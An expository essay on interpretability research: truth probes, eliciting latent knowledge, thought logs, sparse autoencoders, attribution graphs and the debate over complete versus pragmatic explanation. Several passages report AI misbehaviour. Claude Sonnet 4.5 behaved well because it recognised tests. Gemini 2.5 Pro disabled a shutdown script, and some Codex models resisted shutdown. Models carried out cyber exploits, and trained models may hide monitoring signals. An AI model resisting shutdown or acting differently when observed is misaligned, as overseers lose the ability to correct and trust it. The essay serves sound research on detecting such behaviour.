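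Burns has suggested that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be long. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs would be roughly consistent.

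### The reader that reports what a human would conclude

Labels rule out many of these rivals, but only where people can check the answer. In a 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem of extracting a model's knowledge of things that people don't know.

Suppose a model runs a chemical store and receives data from a camera and hundreds of other sensors. Engineers train a probe to read from the model's activations whether the tank is leaking. The resulting probe could report either what the model knows or what an engineer would conclude from the camera.

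| Situation | Can the engineers label it correctly? | Reader of the model's knowledge | Reader of the human conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| tank intact, camera working | yes | intact | intact |
| tank leaking, camera working | yes | leaking | leaking |
| tank leaking, camera stuck on an old picture | no | leaking | intact |

The two readers differ only in the last row, which matters most and has no reliable label. No number of extra examples like the first two rows would separate them. If the training data included some examples like the last row, the engineers would label them "intact", and training would favour the wrong reader.

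The engineers could jam the camera on purpose, inspect the tank by hand and train the reader on the results. This would rule out a reader that imitates someone with only a camera, but not one that imitates someone who can also inspect the tank. Whatever checks the engineers add, a reader that imitates someone with the same checks would still fit the data. Farquhar and colleagues make the related point that supervised probes in general lack a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as distinct from what people know or think the model knows.

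### Four standards for a belief

If matching labels is not enough to distinguish a belief from other representations, further criteria are needed. In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right where the model should have true beliefs, so the test uses settled claims that the training text covers well. If the readings are probabilities, the test should use a scoring rule that gives the best expected score for reporting one's actual confidence. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the reported probability and the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A forecaster who is 70 per cent sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so exaggerating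 raises the expected penalty. The CCS loss instead favours exaggeration. It is 0.16 for outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01, so training pushes the probe to extremes even when the model is unsure.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model with misleading training data could be reasonable and wrong. In the poverty example, a reasonable reader of the training text would believe the careful report's misprinted figure. They chose truth because it is easier to test and better explains why a model performs well. But developers also want to know whether the evidence supports a belief, which accuracy does not measure.

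Coherence requires the readings to fit together. A statement and its negation should get opposite readings, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". A probe that can read "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also be able to read the two joined by "and". Coherence can be tested even when nobody knows the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for even and odd should still add up to 1. As the work on CCS showed, coherence alone cannot identify belief, because common opinion can be coherent too.

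Uniformity requires one method of reading beliefs to work for every subject. A developer can test this by training a probe on statements about cities and applying it to statements about numbers or job candidates. The standard is practical because if a model tracked truth differently for each subject, its developers would not know where to look for its beliefs about a new one. A truth direction fails the standard if it reverses between "larger than" and "smaller than", as it did in the smaller model that Marks and Tegmark tested. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that better methods could make a complicated representation uniformly readable.

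The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. In the paper's example, a model reads that it is raining and picks an umbrella over a newspaper and an apple. The experimenter then moves the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now picks the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation to decide.

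This test requires more than the steering results in the previous section, where the model had to label a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". A direction could control that label without affecting anything else the model does. But Herrmann and Levinstein concede that use is hard to test widely. If an experimenter changes the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should predictably change from "are" to "is". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict because it also depends on the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they behave quite differently.

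A probe could pass parts of all four tests on the statements available today and still be reading human conclusions rather than the model's beliefs. The umbrella test, for instance, cannot distinguish the two when the model and a human agree about umbrellas. The tests strengthen the case for a probe, but they do not supply the missing row of labels.

### From active concepts to attitudes

A developer would also want to know what the model aims at, what it merely supposes and how these states lead to an action. In a 2025 draft, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes to explain AI systems through their propositional attitudes. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, such as that it is hot outside, and it can be true or false. Attitudes towards it include believing it, wanting it to be true, supposing it for the sake of argument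 and giving it a probability.

Knowing which concepts are active in a model does not reveal the model's attitude, such as whether it believes something or has it as a goal. The concepts of killing and of humans are active whether the model represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even knowing the full proposition is not enough. A model may represent that banks often refuse loans to some group because it has learned that this happens, or because it has this outcome as a goal. Similarly, if a user asks a model to suppose that Paris is in Spain, a truth probe that reads "true" for that statement might be detecting the supposition and not a belief.

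Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes from standing ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a network's activations contain its active judgements and its weights contain its standing beliefs. A truth probe takes activations as input, so it can at best read the judgement that the model makes while processing a statement, and someone has to think of the statement first.

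He sets the field the goal of a thought log, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. His own example is a chess program that wants to win, judges that a queen move will do it, and makes the move. For the model that wrote the press release about poverty, an entry might look like this (the contents are invented):

| Attitude | Proposition | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| judgement | The poverty rate in 2020 was 15 per cent. | 0.8 |
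| judgement | The official wants the rate to look low. | 0.95 |
| goal | The press release pleases the official. | |
| action | Write that the rate was 4 per cent. | |

A complete log is impossible because anyone who believes that it is raining is also committed to "it is raining or P" for every proposition P. Chalmers would therefore record only active or important attitudes. He also proposes reason logging, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it, and mechanism logging, which would identify what in the network is responsible for it. In the table, reason logging would link the last line to the second and third. It would also show whether the figure of 15 per cent was supported by anything other than frequent repetition.

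No current method comes close to producing such a log. Each probe that Chalmers discusses covers one proposition, such as whether a black piece occupies a certain square in the board game Othello. Training these probes requires someone to know the facts, and it is unclear how to extend them to goals. A truth direction would apply to any statement, but its user would still have to choose which statements to test. Chalmers sees some progress in work by Feng and colleagues, who use one probe for names, another for countries and a third for which name belongs with which country. Together, these probes can produce a proposition that nobody specified in advance, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

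Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are more open-ended than probes, because they produce a list of active features without researchers choosing what to look for. Chalmers's main example is a dictionary of 34 million features that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with only about 100 active at a time. One of them responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. This comes closer to a log of concepts, but the list doesn't show how the concepts combine into propositions or what attitude the model has to those propositions. Not every feature is a concept, either. A "sycophancy" feature may be active when the model flatters someone, but a model can flatter people without having a concept of flattery.

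Written reasoning has the right form because it consists of sentences and often mentions goals and probabilities. However, it does not always match the computation, it can leave out important attitudes, and it helps only with systems that reason in writing. Training another system to write accurate reports about internal states would require solving the same problem as thought logging.

### Whether there is a fact to read

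This programme assumes that propositions are a suitable unit of analysis. Patricia and Paul Churchland have argued that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms from everyday psychology that a mature science may discard, and their argument looks stronger for a machine so unlike people. A network might hold something more like a map than a list of sentences. Chalmers replies that a map still represents the world as being one way rather than another, and he broadens the definition of an attitude to include it. By this definition even a thermostat has attitudes, since it represents the current temperature and acts to reach a target temperature.

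The reply means that the programme doesn't depend on human psychology. But if a thermostat has attitudes, having them doesn't show much about a system, and the useful question becomes which attitudes it has. A map may also contain more than any list of English sentences can convey, so an accurate log could still leave much out. Chalmers accepts that some contents may need new notation, and that a description of the algorithm may predict behaviour better than attitudes do. He claims that attitudes can explain, in terms people can follow, why a system acted.

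A more serious objection is that the facts may not determine which beliefs and goals a model has. The same action can result from different pairs of belief and goal. The model that wrote "4 per cent" may have believed 15 and wanted to please the official. Or the prompt may have changed the model's belief for the length of the conversation, so that it reported the new figure sincerely. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) present cases in which a prompt does seem to change a model's beliefs, and they think that the beliefs and goals of current models may be underdetermined. This is a problem for any test of a probe on lies, because the tester has to know which statements were lies.

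One response is to gather more behavioural evidence. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play. If it keeps whining after its owner has plainly stopped believing it, the whining is probably a learned habit rather than an attempt to deceive. Experimenters can similarly vary a model's prompt, for instance by asking it to use the poverty rate in a calculation that the official will never see. But each variation is a new prompt, and Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can base its answer on anything in the prompt, so no question can reveal what it thinks independently of context.

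Models' behaviour shows some of the stability expected of beliefs. Ren and colleagues found that larger models more often gave consistent answers when asked about the same fact in several ways. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) also defines a model's beliefs by its consistent answers, but warns that question-answering is a narrow test and that the consistency may not carry over to other settings. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tested whether it helps to predict responses to new prompts. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, which counts against the idea that talk of belief is empty for such models. Their work also offers a possible check on a probe, whose readings should agree with a degree of belief inferred independently from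 behaviour.

Another response is to use the internal facts. In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about them, while Donald Davidson used only behaviour. Lewis's task was imaginary for people, but with a network, developers could check whether a representation of 15 per cent was active while the model wrote 4 per cent, and whether that representation affected other parts of the text.

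Moving from such facts to attitudes requires a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Chalmers groups most existing theories by two principles. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about, which probes measure. The second is that what a state represents depends on what it leads the system to do, which steering measures. He thinks neither principle is sufficient and no complete theory exists. Many philosophers also hold that content depends on the environment. They would say that a person with the same internal structure as someone on Earth, but living on a planet where a different liquid filled the seas, would have no beliefs about water. If they are right, the network's numbers alone do not determine what its states are about, although Chalmers thinks descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" would serve most purposes.

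A model may sometimes have no definite belief for a probe to find. If its answer changes with each rewording of a question, Chalmers would say that it makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. People have such in-between states too. A probe that always outputs "true" or "false" would then be misleading even if every measurement were correct. These cases don't show that attitudes are indeterminate in general. There is much less room for doubt when a model gives the same answer under every rewording, uses that answer in its calculations, and changes its behaviour when someone alters the representation.

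To read a model's beliefs and what they rest on, a developer would have to be able to tell:

- which proposition the model represents, however the sentence is worded;
- whether the model believes it, supposes it or has it as a goal;
- whether the belief is the model's own or one that it attributes to a character, a group or the person who will check the answer;
- how strongly the model believes it, as a credence that is consistent with its other credences;
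- what the belief does, both in the answer and in other tasks;
- which evidence or earlier judgements produced the belief, and how easily new evidence would change it;
- when the model has no settled belief at all.

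## The view that a network can be explained completely

A probe can only find what a researcher thought to look for. People who hold the third view want instead to take a network apart, work out what each part does, and describe how the parts together produce every output. The description would include what the model believes and what those beliefs are based on, along with things nobody had thought to ask about.

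*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal essay by a co-founder of Anthropic, is an early statement of these hopes, though he calls its ideas extremely speculative. Olah gives an example of how easily a search for one property can mislead. One layer of an image classifier detects dog heads. The layer before it has only detectors for snouts, fur, eyes and so on, but together these predict a dog's head so accurately that a linear probe will wrongly indicate a dog-head detector there too. A researcher can usually find support for any plausible hypothesis, even a wrong one, because so much of a network's computation correlates with it. A truth probe could go wrong in the same way, by combining features that usually accompany true statements.

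Olah would therefore start with features and small circuits, because people can check claims about a small enough circuit with mathematical reasoning. He compares these claims to the axioms of mathematics, which mathematicians seldom work from directly but can go back to when they doubt a result. Claims about a model's beliefs or goals would similarly be trustworthy if researchers could reduce them, with effort, to claims about circuits.

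### The argument from enumeration

Developers would like to be able to say that a model will never lie to its users. That claim covers every input the model could receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so testing can only sample them. Machine learning researchers normally measure average performance on inputs similar to the training data, but this claim depends on the worst case, which may occur on inputs that are quite different.

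The network itself is finite. If all its behaviour comes from a fixed set of features and the connections between them, researchers could check the features instead of the inputs. Olah suggests that researchers could enumerate over a complete set of features, and that this would in some sense cover all of the model's behaviour.

Researchers would have to show that the features for deception never feed into the circuits that determine the model's own statements to users. The list could still include those features, because a model has to represent lying to follow a detective novel.

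A partial list gives no such guarantee. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If Claude 3 Sonnet had a billion, the 30 million or so features in Anthropic's dictionary would make up about 3 per cent of them. Even if none of those 30 million had anything to do with sabotage, some of the missing 970 million could. A list that was 99 per cent complete would still leave out 10 million features. Because the methods learn from samples of text, they are most likely to miss features that are seldom active, such as one that responds only to a rare opportunity to do harm.

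Nobody could examine a complete list of features pair by pair, since a billion features form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Olah hopes that features are organised, so that people can understand them through their structure, as they understand a large database. Image classifiers contain families of similar features that differ in one respect, such as the angle of a curve, and the circuits that compute them vary in the same orderly way. Language models seem to have families too, such as neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. Many features also recur across image models, which would save researchers from starting afresh with every new model.

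If that is not enough, other AI systems could do the work. Olah accepts that this may be necessary but would prefer people to do it, partly because developers would otherwise be relying on one AI system to judge the safety of another.

### What a complete list assumes

The argument works only if the features account for the whole computation. A Google DeepMind researcher examines this premise in the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions in activation space, for which there is now considerable evidence. But listing these directions would explain a network completely only if the network represented everything this way and each direction had a meaning people could understand on its own.

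A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter. The counter is essential to the program but doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output, so someone who looked only at which inputs made it high would struggle to identify it. A network could contain variables like this, and researchers would understand them only once they understood the procedure that uses them.

Some of a network's knowledge may not appear in a list of its features. For example, a chess network has to move knights correctly. It could store the rule as a feature and look it up, or it could have many circuits that together produce correct moves without any feature for the rule. The essay takes this distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called the second kind of knowledge tacit. If a model's tendency to deceive were tacit, a search through its features would not find it.

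A longer list does not always bring researchers closer to a complete one, either. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A method with room for more entries might list all nine combinations, from red circle to green square, and lose the fact that the network treats colour and shape separately. At the extreme, the list could have one entry for every example in the data, which would explain nothing. These objections are reasons to doubt that listing features guarantees a complete explanation, but the author works on such lists himself and thinks they can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false.

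### How a sparse autoencoder makes the list

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for directions in the network's activations and treat those, rather than neurons, as the parts.

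An SAE has two halves. The encoder converts an activation x into a long list f, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder uses that list to rebuild the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of the matrix W_dec are the feature directions, and b_enc and b_dec are constants that the SAE also learns. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

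The reconstruction term, on the left, is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The sparsity term is the sum of the entries, which can't be negative, multiplied by a constant λ that researchers choose. It pushes most entries to zero. The directions have to keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the sparsity term by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions.

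The triangle of features from the discussion of superposition shows why both terms are necessary. Its directions are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE has already learned them, b_dec is zero and λ is 0.2. An input that contains only feature A has the activation (1, 0). These are some of the lists that the encoder could produce for it:

| Entries for A, B, C | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of entries | Loss |
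|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9, 0, 0 | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every entry leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The reconstruction term is therefore the same for the correct list (1, 0, 0) and the misleading (2, 1, 1), but the sparsity term is lower for the correct one. The sparsity term also causes a small error, since the loss is lowest when the first entry is 0.9 instead of its true value of 1. Many later SAEs avoid this error by dropping the sparsity term and keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries.

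A simple encoder can produce the best list here. The readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The encoder subtracts 0.1 from each, and the ReLU sets the negative results to zero, which leaves (0.9, 0, 0). When A and B are both present, the same encoder gives 0.4 for each, and the decoder reconstructs only 40 per cent of the activation. This error adds little to the average training loss if the two features rarely occur together. Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly either, so their dictionaries leave out part of what the network represents.

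To describe a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model read them and write a label. Amodei's examples include a feature for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and one for genres of music that express discontent. Researchers can test a label by steering, which means changing the feature's activation and observing the model's output. When Anthropic increased the activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model produced text about the bridge in unrelated conversations.

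### How an attribution graph traces an answer

A dictionary of features doesn't show how the model gets from one feature to another. Researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace those steps for a single prompt.

The researchers first build a replacement model. In each layer, they train a transcoder to stand in for the small ordinary network, whose neurons are hard to interpret. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the small network's output from that network's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. The transcoder's features approximate what the neurons do as closely as possible and are easier to label. In Anthropic's version, a feature in one layer can also contribute directly to the outputs of later layers.

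The copy is imperfect, so the researchers correct it for the prompt they want to study. They run the original model on that prompt, record the attention weights between tokens and the scaling factors from the normalisation steps, and hold both fixed in the replacement model. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the original output and the transcoder's. The replacement model then produces exactly the same activations and answer as the original on this prompt.

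Holding these quantities fixed makes the tracing simple, because only addition and multiplication by constants remain between one feature and the next. The input to any feature is then a sum of contributions, each equal to an earlier feature's activation times a fixed weight.

Amodei describes a model answering the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". Suppose that the input to "Austin" is made up as follows (the numbers are invented):

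| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "capital" feature | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| error terms | | | 0.3 |

The total is 2, of which "Texas" supplies 60 per cent. The graph shows each contribution as an arrow. Researchers work back from the answer to the words of the prompt, delete the weak arrows and group features with similar meanings. The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which they can test on that model. If they suppress the "Texas" features and activate those for California, the model should answer "Sacramento".

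An attribution graph is the closest thing so far to the reason log that Chalmers proposed, since it links a judgement to the earlier states that produced it. But each graph covers only one prompt, and because it holds attention fixed, it does not explain why the model attended to the words it did. Its error terms can also hide an important part of the computation. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and when he wrote, researchers had manually found only a small number of them. To support a claim about every input, researchers would have to combine the graphs into a general account of the network.

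### Why some researchers split the weights instead

SAEs and transcoders are both trained on activations, which show what a network did on a sample of inputs, but the weights determine what it will do on every input. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced parameter decomposition, a method meant to split the weights into separate mechanisms.

Consider a layer with a weight matrix of four numbers that stores two facts (the example is invented). "France" is (1, 0), "Italy" is (0, 1), "Paris" is (1, 1) and "Rome" is (1, −1). The layer must turn each country into its capital, and this matrix does so (a slash separates its two rows):

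W = (1, 1 / 1, −1)

Every number in W is either 1 or −1, and none of them reveals that the matrix stores two facts. But W is the sum of two simpler matrices:

(1, 1 / 1, −1) = (1, 0 / 1, 0) + (0, 1 / 0, −1)

The first matrix on the right maps France to Paris and Italy to zero, and the second maps Italy to Rome and France to zero. When the input is France, deleting the second matrix would not change the output.

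There are many other ways to split W, so the method needs criteria for choosing one. Braun and colleagues use three. The parts must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few parts as possible, and each part should be simple. Splitting W into its four separate numbers meets the first criterion, but France would then need two parts. If W were left whole, each input would need only one part, but that part would contain both facts. The split into two facts does best on all three criteria together.

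In this first version, each part was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a great deal of computation. Later in 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues published stochastic parameter decomposition, a version that needs less. It splits each weight matrix into parts that read along one direction and write along one direction, as both parts of W do. Small additional networks estimate how much each part matters for a given input. Training then weakens the apparently unimportant parts by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same.

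Decomposing a network's weights appeals to people who want a complete explanation because the parts add up to the actual network. An SAE can leave out part of an activation, but a decomposition that reproduces the weights leaves out none of the network's mechanisms. Researchers still have to work out what each part does, and their tests of which parts an input needs depend on the inputs they try. Early experiments showed that the method could recover known mechanisms in very small networks, but did not show that it would work on a large language model.

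### Why understand first?

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes his personal case for the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Four days earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards more immediate problems. Gao had to explain why anyone should pursue full understanding when more modest methods are useful sooner.

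Gao compares those methods to debugging a program by having it print a few values as it runs. Each run gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A proper debugger lets programmers inspect everything the program is doing, and they often discover false assumptions they hadn't noticed making. He thinks interpretability would be most valuable for questions that behaviour cannot settle, such as whether a model is scheming against its developers.

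His other reason is that future systems may differ greatly from current ones. If developers make a model safer without knowing why their method works, they cannot tell when it will stop working. The same is true of someone who repairs software by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears. Developers who understood the mechanism could expect the method to work on later models for the same reasons, or at least see in advance that it would fail.

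Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress without a precise definition of full understanding. For example, if a feature is explained as responding to French cities, researchers can use that explanation to predict the feature's activations, substitute the predictions for the real values, and see whether the model performs as well as before. A similar test for circuits, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is correct. Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker ones. He takes this to mean there is plenty of room to improve. The low scores also show how far the programme was from its goal at the end of 2025.

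As evidence of progress, Gao cites a circuit that researchers published in 2022 for one simple language task. It included more than two dozen attention units with 64 channels each, and it did not cover the small ordinary networks between them. His team can now explain behaviour of about the same complexity with half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in models it trained from scratch to have few connections. Gao hopes to produce a fully interpretable model on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-1, and to use what he learns from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

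One reply under the post argued that no person could hold a whole network in mind, because the world is very detailed and AI systems absorb much of that detail. A person might look up only what was relevant to a particular question, but to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidated it, which again requires knowing the whole network. The commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious if researchers settled for good evidence without certainty. Even good evidence is hard to get, because when a researcher disables one component, others may compensate, so the disabled component appears not to matter. The commenter still wanted people to pursue most of the research that Gao described, partly because it is more likely to apply to future systems.

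This reply is a serious problem for the argument from enumeration, which offers a guarantee only if the list is complete. It is less of a problem for Gao's reasons, because a programmer can find a fault without understanding every line of the program, and a better explanation can make a failure easier to foresee even if some of the network stays unexplained.

Other commenters supported Gao by pointing to a weakness in simpler monitoring: a model trained against a signal of bad behaviour may learn to hide the signal. One of them thought that a deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause and might be harder to evade. That commenter considered a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with much help from AI. Another, a mathematician, asked whether there might be a good explanation for each small region of the possible inputs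 but none that covered them all. In that case, researchers could explain any given answer but would still have no list to enumerate.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability is more feasible than it looks. Goodfire builds interpretability tools and has a commercial interest in the answer. It points out that biologists have learned a great deal from indirect and imperfect measurements, whereas researchers can record every number in a network and repeat any experiment as often as they like. It also guesses that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time at the time, but it accepts that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually explain.

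### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei's essay of April 2025 set a date for the ambition. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. More cautiously, he said he would bet strongly on such a scan within five to ten years. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

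His evidence that interpretability could find problems came partly from an exercise at Anthropic. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a fault to find.

The target is also less demanding than Olah's hope. A scan could detect most problems without a complete list of features, but it would still not justify the claim that a model will never lie.

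By late 2026, interpretability had become a regular part of Anthropic's safety work. In the October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, include evidence from interpretability. But the roadmap has no dated goal for interpretability. The company also retired its alignment goal while it considered which goals would be most effective.

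Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the interpretability team's main focus had historically been a long-term attempt to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, the team had shifted substantially towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason was that models had engaged in unwanted behaviour, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. Another was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes direct monitoring of their activations more urgent.

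## The view that understanding will stay partial and can still be useful

Two arguments support this view. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that present methods are nowhere near a complete explanation of a network and that developers can do a lot without one. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a large network may be too complex to explain in a way a person could grasp. One can accept either argument without the other, because whether developers need a complete explanation is a separate question from whether one is possible.

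### Why DeepMind's team gave up on completeness

The team itself used to aim for near-complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post that Gao replied to, explains why the team stopped. SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained, and larger SAEs keep revealing new concepts in that part, so the team sees no sign that the unexplained part will disappear. Superposition may also spread features across several layers. Current models write long chains of reasoning, choose words partly at random and use outside tools, which makes the process that produces an answer much more complicated than a single pass through the network. Gao's alternative is to build networks that are easy to interpret, but the team sees no sign that this will become efficient enough for leading models.

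The team sees a network as having some prominent structure that people can understand, plus a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Researchers have made progress on the structure but very little on the heuristics. The team is willing to leave the heuristics unexplained, or to put limits on their effect.

Its main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero in these tests, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers recorded its activations on two contrasting prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation. They then subtracted the difference between the two, a vector, from the activations while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They knew very little about how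 the model recognised a test, and SAEs did no better than this single vector. The vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have raised the rate directly. The DeepMind team doubts this but says researchers have to check for it.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

In 2024 the team worked on making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says he learned little from the first half of that year. The scores improved, but nobody knew how useful a given improvement was. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that such scores can mislead. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations.

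The team now measures progress by proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective test on today's models, chosen because success would be evidence of progress towards a goal for future ones. These are some of the team's examples, with ways in which each could mislead:

| Goal for future models | Proxy task today | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stop them behaving differently in tests | Suppress this behaviour in a current model | The intervention may cause the misbehaviour it seems to reveal |
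| Find their hidden goals | Train a goal into a model and ask researchers who don't know it to find it | The training documents may give the goal away |
| Detect deception | Detect lies in realistic settings, for example about faked tests | The detector may catch only open admissions |

For each task, the team tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. It designs something more complicated only if these fail. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it not to resist. Its reasoning showed confusion about which instruction took priority, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown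 took priority, the model always complied, so they did not examine its activations. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted when given the same instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

### How sparse autoencoders lost to a linear probe

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs were useful for detecting harmful user requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, texts designed to get past a model's refusals. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

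They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 of the same kind. They also tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different innocent requests, to check whether a probe had learned some accidental feature of the training data. The researchers expected SAE probes to do well on these unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, including numbers that match the labels by accident, whereas a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to rely on accidental matches.

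The results were the opposite. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data well and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

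The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. These probes performed worse than a probe on the original activations, by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAEs had evidently discarded information about harmful intent, and the loss mattered more in new situations.

SAEs did help clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmless from harmful prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

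Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority because other studies had also found poor results in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They did not conclude that SAEs are useless or that everyone should stop working on them. Their experiment could not distinguish between two possible explanations for the poor result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. Or these SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts, and better ones would find them.

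One of those studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that SAE probes only rarely beat ordinary methods across many datasets. It is not fully independent evidence, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda were co-authors, but the researchers had hoped for the opposite result. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how they were repeatedly misled by promising results for SAEs that disappeared when they looked harder for a strong alternative.

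A commenter on the DeepMind results thought the test was unfair because it began with a human concept and labelled examples of it, which are the ideal conditions for a linear probe. If the model uses a slightly different concept, which agrees with the human labels 98 per cent of the time, an SAE that found the model's concept would score worse than a probe fitted to the labels, even though it described the model more accurately. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. The objection is a good reason not to treat the result as settling whether SAEs are useful for understanding models. It doesn't help a developer who needs to detect harmful requests, because the developer wants the human concept.

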